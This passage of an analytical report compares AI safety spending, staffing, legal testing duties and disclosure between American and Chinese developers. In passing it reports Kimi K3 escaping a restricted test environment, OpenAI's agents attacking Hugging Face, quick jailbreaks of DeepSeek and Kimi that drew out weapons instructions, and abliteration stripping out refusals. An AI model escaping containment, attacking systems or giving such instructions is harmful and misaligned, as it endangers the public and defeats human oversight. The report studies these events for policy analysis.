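Counting papers avoids treating a short announcement as equal to months of research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) collected 80 safety papers with strong links to Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. The researchers read each title and abstract themselves and assigned the paper to the one category that fitted best. Their list shows which problems the companies worked on, but it can't be used to calculate safety's share of papers because it has no matching count of capability papers. It also leaves out unpublished research and work shared in other forms, such as blog posts.

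*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, using research from 2020 to March 2025. OpenAI had 64 papers on generative AI and Anthropic 62, after an adjustment for authorship. Even so, their work on safety and reliability was cited far more than that of any of the universities, as was Google DeepMind's.

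Citations measure influence, which may have little to do with how much a company spent. A lab can study a model that nobody else has, and other researchers will cite the result because they have no alternative. Still, the comparison suggests that a few well-resourced teams can shape the field, and that universities have less influence despite having many more researchers.

Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, maintains a separate database of China's safety papers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, reported in October 2026 that roughly one in ten of these papers come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also builds the InternLM family of general-purpose models. This figure cannot be compared with the American count, which gives the share of a company's own papers that are about safety. A laboratory could write a tenth of China's safety papers while devoting 2%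 or 50% of its own research to safety.

### Grants for independent work

Much safety research takes place outside AI companies, at non-profits that depend on donations. ChinaTalk estimated that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety. It found that independent safety work in China has "basically no money".

The Western total is large compared with what less-resourced developers spend. Z.ai and MiniMax together spent $357 million on research compute in the twelve-month periods that Epoch AI examined. The American non-profit FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is more than the hypothetical $25 million testing programme would cost, though the funders may pay it over several years.

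Charitable giving is so much smaller in China than in the United States that Chinese AI safety groups would have far less funding than Western ones even if Chinese donors cared just as much about AI safety. American charities received $557 billion in 2023, 27 times the $21 billion that Chinese charities received. The gap in billionaire wealth is smaller, at about four to one. ChinaTalk cites Forbes figures of 989 billionaires with $8.4 trillion in the United States and 539 with $2.2 trillion in China. If AI safety received the same share of Chinese donations as Western safety funding is of American donations, it would get $9 million to $23 million a year in China.

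Two Chinese laws from 2016 help explain why independent groups receive less than that. The Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. It also places charity work under the Communist Party's leadership. Donors tend to choose causes the government already recognises as useful. In 2023, health received 37% of donations, education 25% and scientific research about 10%. Companies supplied 77% of the money, whereas in the United States individuals gave 67%. A Chinese group with an unusual research idea therefore has few private donors to approach.

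China's Overseas NGO Law limits help from abroad. Foreign non-profits must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and public-security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits switched from 80–90% foreign funding to 80–90% domestic funding. A Western foundation wanting to fund safety research in China would have to find an organisation acceptable to the government. ChinaTalk doubted that Beijing would allow foreign funding on a large scale even if it took AI risks seriously.

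The difference may grow. ChinaTalk predicted that Western safety philanthropy would pass $1 billion in 2027, after share sales make employees of OpenAI and Anthropic rich. Some of that money will probably go to politics. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expected many of these employees to try to influence AI policy and warned that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington were ready to take their money. So $1 billion in donations would fund much less than $1 billion of safety research, and only part of that would pay for compute.

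### State-backed safety work in China

Philanthropy is a misleading measure of all Chinese safety work, because government-backed institutions do most of it. ChinaTalk names four of the largest:

- Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has a dedicated safety programme and released a safety platform called Shu'an in 2026.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which also trains models, such as Emu3.5.
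- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a large think tank under the industry ministry.
- TC260, a national standards committee with a working group on AI safety. Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group.

None of them works mainly on safety, so they divide staff and money between safety and other tasks, much as companies do. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, began in February 2025 as a network of people who already worked at universities and state-backed bodies. It had no staff or budget of its own, so adding up its members' salaries separately would count the same people twice.

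These organizations still produce substantial work. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a framework for managing severe risks from advanced models, and a companion report tested more than 20 models in seven risk areas, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. Comparing only grants would leave out the laboratory's contribution.

China has few researchers who can choose problems without state approval. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reached the same conclusion as ChinaTalk. It describes American non-profits in which a few people persuade one wealthy patron to fund them and then pursue an unpopular idea for years, and it claims that nearly all of the Western safety field began this way. Chinese developers therefore have fewer independent groups whose tests and methods they could use.

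### The ratio of 10,000 to 1

Campaigners often claim that the world spends 10,000 times as much on making AI more capable as on making it safe. They usually credit Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The figure seems to have spread through talks and interviews, without a published calculation to support it.

Other versions are much lower. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, credited Russell with a ratio of 2,000 to 1 in a podcast that Shortform's *AI Expert Warns* summarised. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* gives a range from 200 to 1 to 1,200 to 1 and adds that the answer depends on how you count. The two figures credited to Russell differ fivefold, which suggests that they illustrate a large imbalance rather than measure it.

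The 10,000 to 1 ratio cannot describe spending inside a leading lab. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, so the ratio would leave about $1.9 million for safety, enough to pay five junior researchers $350,000 each. If all 373 people in the Glass.ai count earned that much, their pay would total $131 million, and the four labs would have to spend $1.3 trillion a year on capability to reach 10,000 to 1. Some of the 373 are temporary fellows or bug bounty participants who earn less, but even if average pay were a third of that, the labs would need to spend more than $400 billion a year.

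The ratio comes closer if safety spending includes only donations and capability spending includes the whole industry's construction spending. The table combines figures from different years and definitions to show how much the ratio depends on what is counted.

| Spending counted as capability | Spending counted as safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. data centres, 2026: about $800 billion | Western philanthropy: $250–600 million a year | 1,300–3,200 to 1 |
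| OpenAI's research compute, 2024: $5 billion | A hypothetical testing programme: $25 million | 200 to 1 |
| Anthropic's training compute, 2025: $4.1 billion | Pay of 119 safety staff at $350,000: $42 million | about 100 to 1 |
| OpenAI's research and development, 2025: $19.18 billion | Western philanthropy: $250–600 million a year | 32–77 to 1 |

Every row has faults. The first overstates capability spending because data centres also serve customers and run software unrelated to AI. The second and third omit most of the compute the labs use for safety, and the fourth compares one company with donations to a whole field.

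An older estimate of safety spending gives a higher ratio of capability to safety spending, but still one below 10,000 to 1. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* put the world total for safety at just over $100 million in 2024. At 10,000 to 1, capability spending that year would have been about $1 trillion, more than the expected cost of all U.S. data centres in 2026. The "3 OOMs" in the title (three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold) is the gap between actual safety spending and the amount the economist Charles Jones calculated the United States should spend, at least $290 billion a year.

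Counting Safe Superintelligence's funding as safety spending could by itself change the industry-wide ratio. The company, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, has raised a reported $8 billion (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*), or about $3.4 billion a year over the 28 months from its founding to October 2026. Adding that annual figure to Western philanthropy would lower the ratio in the first row of the table to about 200 to 1. But the company also intends to make AI more capable, so an analyst could just as easily count the money on the other side of the ratio.

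Russell may have had a narrower comparison in mind. At a United Nations meeting in 2024, he said that the resources of universities and governments for safety research were "a drop in the bucket" and that companies needed to do more, according to ITU's *AI Governance Day*. A ratio of 10,000 to 1 is conceivable if safety includes only such public research and capability includes every data centre. At that ratio, $800 billion for capability would correspond to about $80 million for safety. This comparison would reflect public funding for safety and give little indication of how any developer divides its compute.

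| Measure | Developers covered | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff, March 2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI | 373 of more than 11,000, or about 3.4% | Misses staff who work on safety part of the time; the total includes sales staff |
| Safety's share of publications | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind, falling at Anthropic | Labs keep much of their capability research secret |
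| Number of safety papers, 2024 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | 80 papers | No count of other papers to compare with |
| Citations of safety research, 2020 to March 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far ahead of six universities | Measures influence instead of effort |
| Share of Chinese safety papers | Shanghai AI Laboratory | About one in ten | Does not show how much of the laboratory's own work concerns safety |
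| Philanthropic grants | Independent groups, not developers | $250–600 million a year in the West, almost nothing in China | Leaves out spending by companies and governments |
| Capability spending compared with safety spending | The whole industry | From 200 to 1 up to 10,000 to 1 in published claims | No agreed definition of either kind of spending |

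## How scarce compute shapes testing and release

A developer with few chips usually devotes nearly all of them to serving current customers and building the next model. Tests required by law come next, and voluntary tests, which a developer can skip without penalty, come last. This ranking is an inference from what executives have said, how companies have spent their money and which test results they have released, since no company has published one.

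When demand for compute rises, the lowest-priority use loses chips first. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips and uses 10,000 for customers, 9,000 for its next model and 1,000 for voluntary safety tests. If customer demand rises by 10% and the company protects its next model, the tests lose all their chips. A leading lab can face the same shortage, but it can rent extra chips more easily.

### Customers and the next model

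The best evidence that customers get compute first is Lin Junyang's statement that meeting daily demand took most of his team's compute at Alibaba. Z.ai's prices are weak evidence of a shortage. The company raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% in the week it launched its GLM-5 model, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. A company short of chips may raise prices to hold down demand, but any company with a popular product might also raise them.

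Demand from abroad also makes it harder for Chinese developers to spare chips for testing. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues heard at an AI conference in Shanghai in July that Chinese customers pay little for text models, so foreign customers now drive the growth of Chinese developers' inference revenue (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). A developer that turns those customers away to free chips for testing gives up its main source of revenue growth.

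Some start-ups put developing their next model ahead of serving customers. Z.ai, for example, put about 95% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 into research and development. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety*, from the newsletter Inferential Gap (2026), interprets a July 2026 letter to staff from Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie as a justification for putting expensive fundamental research ahead of near-term revenue. Companies therefore differ on whether customers or the next model come first, but judging by Alibaba's account and Z.ai's spending, neither company has much compute left for anything else.

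Engineers are scarce too. Graylin and colleagues report that adapting models to Chinese chips takes a lot of engineering time, which a developer with enough Nvidia chips can spend on other work. Some of the engineers who adapt the models could otherwise build test environments or monitoring systems.

The race to release the next model also leaves less time for testing. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. This is an outsider's estimate, and companies can also test a model during training.

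A developer can partly make up for a shortage of chips by taking longer to test. It needs about 3,000 test runs to be fairly sure of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs. Suppose each run lasts three days and a server with eight chips can handle 20 runs at once. Doing all the runs at the same time would take 1,200 chips, about 5.5% of the number Z.ai could have rented with its 2025 spending. Doing them in four batches over 12 days would take about 300 chips, or 1.4%. Z.ai could afford either, but if it released the model two days after finishing it, it could not complete any of the three-day runs before release.

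### China's content tests

Chinese law requires some tests before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must assess the service's security and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. More than 6,000 companies are on the resulting list, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, and a small industry of vendors offers to guide others through the process.

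The assessment consists largely of questions with acceptable and unacceptable answers. The standards committee TC260 set out the numbers in a technical document in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took its place in November 2025 and kept the same approach. The 2024 document requires three banks of questions:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
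| General questions that might draw out prohibited content | 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused in a sample of 300 |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At most 5% refused in a sample of 300 |

The last bank includes questions about China's political system, history and culture that the model has to answer acceptably, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

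The document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting terrorism or spreading pornography. The other four cover discrimination, commercial offences, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine.

These tests take very little compute. If the model answers each of the 3,000 questions in 1,000 tokens, it writes 3 million tokens, which would cost about $10 at the $3.20 per million that Z.ai charged for GLM-5's output. One person would need 53 hours to check a sample of 1,600 answers at two minutes each. Companies spend far more on writing the questions, filtering training data, preparing documents and retraining a model that fails. These are mostly fixed costs in staff time.

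Complying with the law therefore takes more staff time than chips, and that time goes towards prohibited content. Some of the work may help with wider dangers, since a model that refuses to promote terrorism may also refuse to help plan an attack. But a bank of questions cannot show whether an agent can break into a company's network, because that test requires giving the agent tools and a network to attack.

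Graylin and colleagues found that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance and already consider the rules burdensome. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the rules probably slow Chinese developers, but only those making products for the public. According to Inferential Gap, the rules don't cover models that a company uses internally or model weights that it uploads to a platform such as Hugging Face. A developer that only publishes weights can therefore skip the legally required tests as well as the voluntary ones.

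Chinese law goes further than American law in some other areas. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index praised China's binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. They thought the rules made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some measures. Neither rule requires developers to test how dangerous a model could be.

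### The September 2026 framework

TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework shows that Chinese officials take severe AI risks seriously. Its preface says that AI has begun to improve itself in ways that people may be unable to predict or control. The dangers it lists include models that obtain permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their abilities or get round safeguards.

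The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces official concern about losing control of AI to the first version of the framework in 2024, which discussed AI that copies itself and seeks power. The 2025 version added preventing loss of control to its principles.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes guidelines for model developers, principles for grading risks and an appendix on managing agents. But these are recommendations, and the framework calls promoting innovation the first priority. SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, concluded that the framework imposes no mandatory duties tied to a model's capability. So if a developer's model becomes much better at cyber attacks, the framework creates no new legal duty to test it or publish the results.

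In a May 2026 policy, three Chinese government bodies told developers to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents. Chinese officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. If the final standard requires specific tests, developers will have to find chips and staff for work that many can now postpone.

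### Size thresholds in Europe and the United States

European and American laws deal more directly with dangerous capabilities, but their heaviest duties fall on developers of the largest models.

| Law | Threshold for the heaviest duties | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations to train the model | Evaluate the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
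| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |

Illinois' SB 315 also places its heaviest duties on the largest developers. In California, a company that trains a model above the compute threshold but earns less than $500 million has lighter duties, mainly publishing a report on each new model and reporting incidents. In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and the European Commission can also designate a model below it. A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can meet these requirements. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic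 risk, and smaller companies can comply in simpler ways.

The thresholds exempt developers that cannot afford training runs large enough to reach them. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $22 million and one of 10²⁶ costs about $220 million, slightly more than Z.ai spent on all its research compute in the year to mid-2025. In May 2026 Inferential Gap reported that no known Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations, and that it was unclear which ones had reached the European threshold of 10²⁵. DeepSeek's R1, at an estimated 4 × 10²⁴, was below both.

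Chinese start-ups may soon earn too much for low revenue to exempt them from the American rules. By September 2026, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax were each selling at a rate of more than $500 million a year. California counts revenue from the previous calendar year, so the effect would come later. Only the compute threshold would then exempt them, and they raised enough money in 2026 to afford a training run that crosses it.

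The size thresholds spare small developers a large fixed cost. But training compute is becoming a worse measure of danger, because copying and distillation let developers reach similar abilities with fewer operations. For example, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short cyber tasks as an American model four months older. A law based only on operation counts could require tests for the American model and none for GLM-5.2.

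Inferential Gap argues that the European rules are the most likely to change what Chinese developers do, because the rules have a lower threshold and Europe is a large market. It predicted that several companies would hurry to comply before enforcement began in August 2026. A company that earns little in Europe could instead stop offering its models there.

### Voluntary tests

Most less-resourced developers are not required to test whether their models could help with biological weapons or cyber attacks, or escape human control. Inferential Gap argues that a company that is behind its rivals, short of chips and unconvinced that its models could cause a catastrophe will naturally use its compute to make its models more capable. To show how much compute safety work can need, it notes that OpenAI uses up to 16% of the compute for some launches on a system that applies its safety policies.

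Some people at Chinese labs made a similar argument to Graylin and colleagues. They said U.S. chip restrictions leave fewer resources for testing, and a developer with too few chips is more likely to cut corners. Their companies would benefit if the U.S. relaxed the restrictions, so they have a reason to blame the restrictions. None is reported to have named a test that a lab cancelled for lack of chips.

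Writing a safety policy takes almost no compute, and several smaller developers have done it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that have published policies on severe risks. The list includes the coding start-up Magic, Canada's Cohere and South Korea's Naver, but no Chinese company. A policy can commit a company to expensive tests later, which may make a developer with few chips reluctant to publish one.

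Companies' safety promises have not always led to public evidence of testing. More than 20 Chinese companies signed AI safety commitments that included research on severe risks, but Inferential Gap found that the companies had not publicly explained how they were meeting those commitments. Z.ai was the only Chinese AI company to sign the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, but by the February 2025 deadline, an independent tracker had found no evidence that it had acted in any of the five main areas.

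### What nine Chinese developers have published

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis published a review of safety disclosures by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It covered models released from 2021 to 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reported the main results.

| Releases | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All releases reviewed | 857 | 100% |
| With a published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
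| With such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| With no safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The 31 releases include the nine in the third row. For the other 22 releases, people could start using the model before they could read the result. Another 13 releases are in neither the 31 nor the 813, possibly because they came with only general statements about safety.

SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if it gave a result for a named model on a subject such as harmful answers, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. The result could be a number or a substantive conclusion, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). A statement that the company had tested the model or trained it to be safe did not count. The researchers looked for results in model cards, release notes and technical reports.

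They also did not count a result for one model toward its other sizes and versions. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of only the largest, its disclosure rate is 12.5%, even if the largest is the only one capable enough to be dangerous. The total includes 741 models intended for products and 116 for research, and some of these models date from years when safety reports were rare everywhere. The 3.6% figure therefore probably understates how often Chinese developers publish results for their most capable recent models.

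In May 2026, Inferential Gap examined the latest technical reports, blog posts or model cards from eight Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and found no safety results. SemiAnalysis reported that no major Chinese developer had published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber attacks, biology and loss of control for a leading text model.

The review gives no comparable count for U.S. companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some major models, but they also release smaller versions and updates, so their disclosure rate under the same definition could be much lower than their reputation suggests. They have, however, published the kind of dangerous-capability results that SemiAnalysis could not find in China. SemiAnalysis warned against using its percentages to rank the nine companies, because each names and counts its versions differently.

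A missing result does not prove that a company skipped the test, as SemiAnalysis warned. For example, all companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have to pass the content tests, but they rarely publish their scores. The state think tank CAICT has tested models from several companies without disclosing which model got which score, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (2025). In one round, it tried to bypass the safeguards of 16 models. SemiAnalysis could not have counted those results, because outsiders cannot match them to specific models.

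Publishing a result that already exists needs almost no compute. If Chinese developers run many tests in private, something other than compute must explain why they don't publish the results, such as fear of bad publicity or the lack of any requirement to publish. If they run few tests, a shortage of chips could be part of the reason. The SemiAnalysis count doesn't show which is the case.

### DeepSeek's account of its testing

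DeepSeek says it tests its models for safety and red-teams them throughout development, Mint reported. In a public document on model training, it says it uses specialised data to bring its models closer to human values, and combines automatic filters with human review to remove problems from its data. It is also developing internal systems for managing risk. For agents, it advises users to restrict permissions, isolate complex tasks and require human approval for important actions.

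DeepSeek discloses that it does red-teaming, but not how many attacks it tried, how many succeeded or which version it tested. This describes a process, so it would not count as a result under SemiAnalysis's definition. The advice on agents also leaves much of the work to the people who use the model.

According to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, DeepSeek's technical papers include a test in which jailbreaks worked up to three times as often on a DeepSeek model as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. The company said that a separate "risk control system" had solved the problem.

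Researchers at the China Media Project then tried simple jailbreaks on DeepSeek's website, where this system was presumably running. Within about five minutes, they obtained instructions for making drugs, explosives and a biological weapon. The test was informal, but it suggests that the system worked less well than DeepSeek claimed. Even if the system worked perfectly, it would not cover downloaded copies of the model.

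### Why scarce compute favours open weights

Publishing a model's weights lets other companies pay for the chips that run it. Z.ai's share of GLM-5.3 Flash use on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% while total use grew by 17%, so the amount Z.ai served there fell by about 71%. Z.ai could use the freed chips for research, though it lost the revenue from that use.

Open release also helps a developer with a slightly weaker model win users, because companies can adapt the model to their needs and run it on their own machines or with the cheapest host. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) adds that open models make AI cheap to use in Chinese factories, logistics and robotics, which gives the Chinese government a reason to support them.

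Leaders of Chinese labs told Graylin and colleagues that they faced no government pressure to close their models. They gave commercial reasons for their choices, including Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed. Alibaba is short of chips too, so it is a counterexample to the idea that scarce compute leads directly to open release. But it also has a large cloud business and earns more when customers use its models there. The link between scarce chips and open weights is therefore a plausible inference, and scarcity is probably one reason among several.

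Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* concludes that Chinese officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the government was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. By late October, new export controls on AI had followed, but Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that it expected open-weight releases to continue.

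### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes weights cannot monitor or filter the copies that other people run, which also saves it the cost of doing so. In the GLM-5.3 Flash example, Z.ai would have had to pay for filters on only 22% of the traffic.

A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to limit access to it, because the people it would have excluded can get the weights from anyone who has a copy. OpenAI planned to limit access in this way for its Astra model, giving a small group of testers its full cyber abilities and everyone else a more restricted version.

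A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. If testers find a serious flaw in a hosted model, the company can correct it for all users or switch the model off. A corrected open-weight model helps only those who choose to replace the old one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore recommends that developers open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can reduce its risks effectively.

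Safety training remains in the weights when a model is released, but users can remove it. One technique, abliteration, takes little compute. It finds the internal activity associated with refusing a request and suppresses it without retraining the model. A developer that wants to know how dangerous its open-weight model could be has to test both the model it plans to publish and a copy with the refusals removed.

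Open weights also have safety benefits, although the developer cannot regain control of the model after release. Outside researchers can inspect and test the model without the developer's permission, as the British and American governments did with GLM-5.2. Hugging Face used the same model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, after more restricted American models proved less useful.

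Open release reduces the compute a developer needs to serve and monitor a model, but it makes testing beforehand more important because the developer cannot correct mistakes later. Developers with few chips therefore have the strongest reason to release openly but the least spare compute for those tests.

### Z.ai's pledge and the staged release of GLM-5.3

In his July 2026 letter, Tang wrote that Z.ai planned to commit resources "on the order of ten billion" to interpretability. He did not name the currency. Inferential Gap assumed Chinese yuan, which would make the sum about $1.5 billion. That would be seven times what Z.ai spent on research compute in the year to mid-2025, and 60 times the cost of the hypothetical $25 million testing programme.

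The letter was a statement of intent to staff and investors after a volatile week for Z.ai's shares, and the published excerpts set no deadline for the spending. Spread over five years, the pledge would come to $300 million a year. Spending half of that on compute at $2 per chip-hour would rent about 8,600 H100s continuously. Z.ai's record on the Seoul commitments is a reason to doubt that it will follow through, but the company had just raised about $4 billion by selling new shares, so it could now afford the research. Inferential Gap suggests watching whether Z.ai hires many interpretability researchers.

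Z.ai gave a more concrete sign of change on 14 August, when it announced its next model, GLM-5.3, and said it would release the model in stages because of its cyber abilities. The company said GLM-5.3 had found nearly 2,500 vulnerabilities in real software, and it began publishing a record of which ones it had disclosed. GLM-5.3 led one benchmark for finding vulnerabilities. It was much better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting them, though still well behind Anthropic's Mythos.

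Z.ai called these abilities "emergent", but it had trained the model on tasks that involved finding vulnerabilities. By choosing to improve this skill, the company also created a need for more safety work.

Subscribers to Z.ai's coding services got the model first. Selected security partners were to test it next, followed by customers who use it through their own software. Z.ai planned to publish the weights last, after finishing its safety evaluations and red-teaming. On its own services, it used a filter and a second system that monitored the model's reasoning for harmful cyber activity. For downloaded copies, it relied on safety training meant to prevent abuse without blocking legitimate security work.

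GLM-5.3's developer delayed publishing the model's weights. According to Inferential Gap, this was the first time a Chinese developer had explicitly staged a release for safety reasons. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also attributes the delay to cyber risk. The delay shows that a developer with fewer resources can put some testing ahead of a quick open release.

However, Z.ai's announcement indicated that the weights would follow only two weeks after launch. Moonshot had taken 11 days to publish the weights of Kimi K3, apparently for technical reasons, so Z.ai's planned delay was only three days longer. Two weeks is enough for the four batches of three-day tests described earlier, but it leaves only two days to study the results and retrain the model.

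A fixed date also conflicts with the purpose of staging a release, because the tests might uncover a problem that can't be solved by then. The American start-up Thinking Machines says its staged releases don't automatically end with published weights. Z.ai acknowledged that no developer can control every later change to an open model, but it did not say whether it would test a version with the refusals removed.

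### Moonshot's review of its Kimi models

In September 2026, Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi models, working as agents, to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. Mint's report gives no details of the researchers' method or the results of the review.

The missing details would show what Moonshot could fix. The company could correct a weakness in its own service's filters for everyone using that service. If the weakness was in the model itself, Moonshot would have to retrain it, and people with downloaded copies could keep using the old version. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 only two months earlier. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model to date.

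In August, before the review, Kimi K3 had escaped from a restricted environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Agents built on American models have done the same, so the escape does not show that K3 was unusually unsafe. But OpenAI could restrict access to its models after its agents attacked Hugging Face, while Moonshot could not do this with K3 because it had already published the model's weights.

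Neither incident proves that Moonshot skipped tests because it lacked chips. The company may have run tests that missed the problem, or seen the risk and accepted it. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in late October that Kimi was curbing offensive cyber use. Moonshot can apply such limits to its own service and to later models, but not to copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

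## Whether compute explains the differences in safety between developers

Z.ai and Moonshot have far fewer chips than OpenAI, and they publish far less about safety. People at Chinese labs told Graylin and colleagues that the shortage of chips is one reason for the shortage of testing. If the chip shortage is the main reason, developers with similar compute should have similar safety records, and the gaps between developers should be widest in work that needs many chips. A developer's record should also improve as its compute grows.

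### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders.
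- Current harms (9) covers results on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers written rules for identifying and handling severe risks.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers a company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
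- Information sharing (10) covers published documentation, voluntary commitments, incident reports and positions on regulation.

The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew well and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains, so the four governance indicators together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

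No company scored higher than a C+. Anthropic came first, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the previous edition in December 2025, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

### Grades and compute

The table lists the grades alongside Epoch AI's chip estimates. The last column uses the institute's evidence to count the areas, out of five, in which each company had published tests of its flagship model. The five areas are biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, automated AI research, scheming against human control, and manipulation.

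| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Index grade | Score (A = 4, F = 0) | Areas with published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | C+ | 2.66 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | C | 2.28 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | C | 2.01 | 5 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | D+ | 1.32 | 4 |
| Z.ai | About 22,000 | D- | 0.88 | 0 |
| Alibaba | No estimate | D- | 0.87 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.62 million | F | 0.65 | 4 |
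| DeepSeek | No estimate | F | 0.47 | 0 |
| Mistral | No estimate | F | 0.33 | 0 |

Z.ai's figure is inferred from its 2025 spending, so it is rougher than the others. Z.ai published a score on a cyber benchmark, but the institute did not count it as a risk assessment.

The last column fits the compute explanation well. All five developers with more than 600,000 H100-equivalents published tests in at least four areas, and the other four published none. But those five are also the only American companies in the index, so compute may not be the reason for the difference.

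The overall scores fit less neatly. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of developers and d is the difference between a developer's two ranks. For the six developers with a compute figure, the squared differences add up to 8, so ρ is 1 − 48 ÷ 210, or 0.77. This fairly strong correlation comes mostly from the three leading labs, which have the most compute and the highest scores.

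For some pairs of developers, the difference in safety scores doesn't match the difference in compute. Meta had 84% of Anthropic's compute but half its score. Alibaba and Z.ai scored almost the same, although Alibaba's investment plans suggest that its AI team has many more chips than Z.ai.

The clearest exception is xAI, which had about 28 times as much compute as Z.ai and a lower score. Renting as many chips as xAI had would cost about $11 billion a year at $2 per chip-hour, and a $25 million testing programme would be about 0.2% of that. xAI's parent company also rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so xAI probably had chips available for tests.

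### Gaps in work that needs few chips

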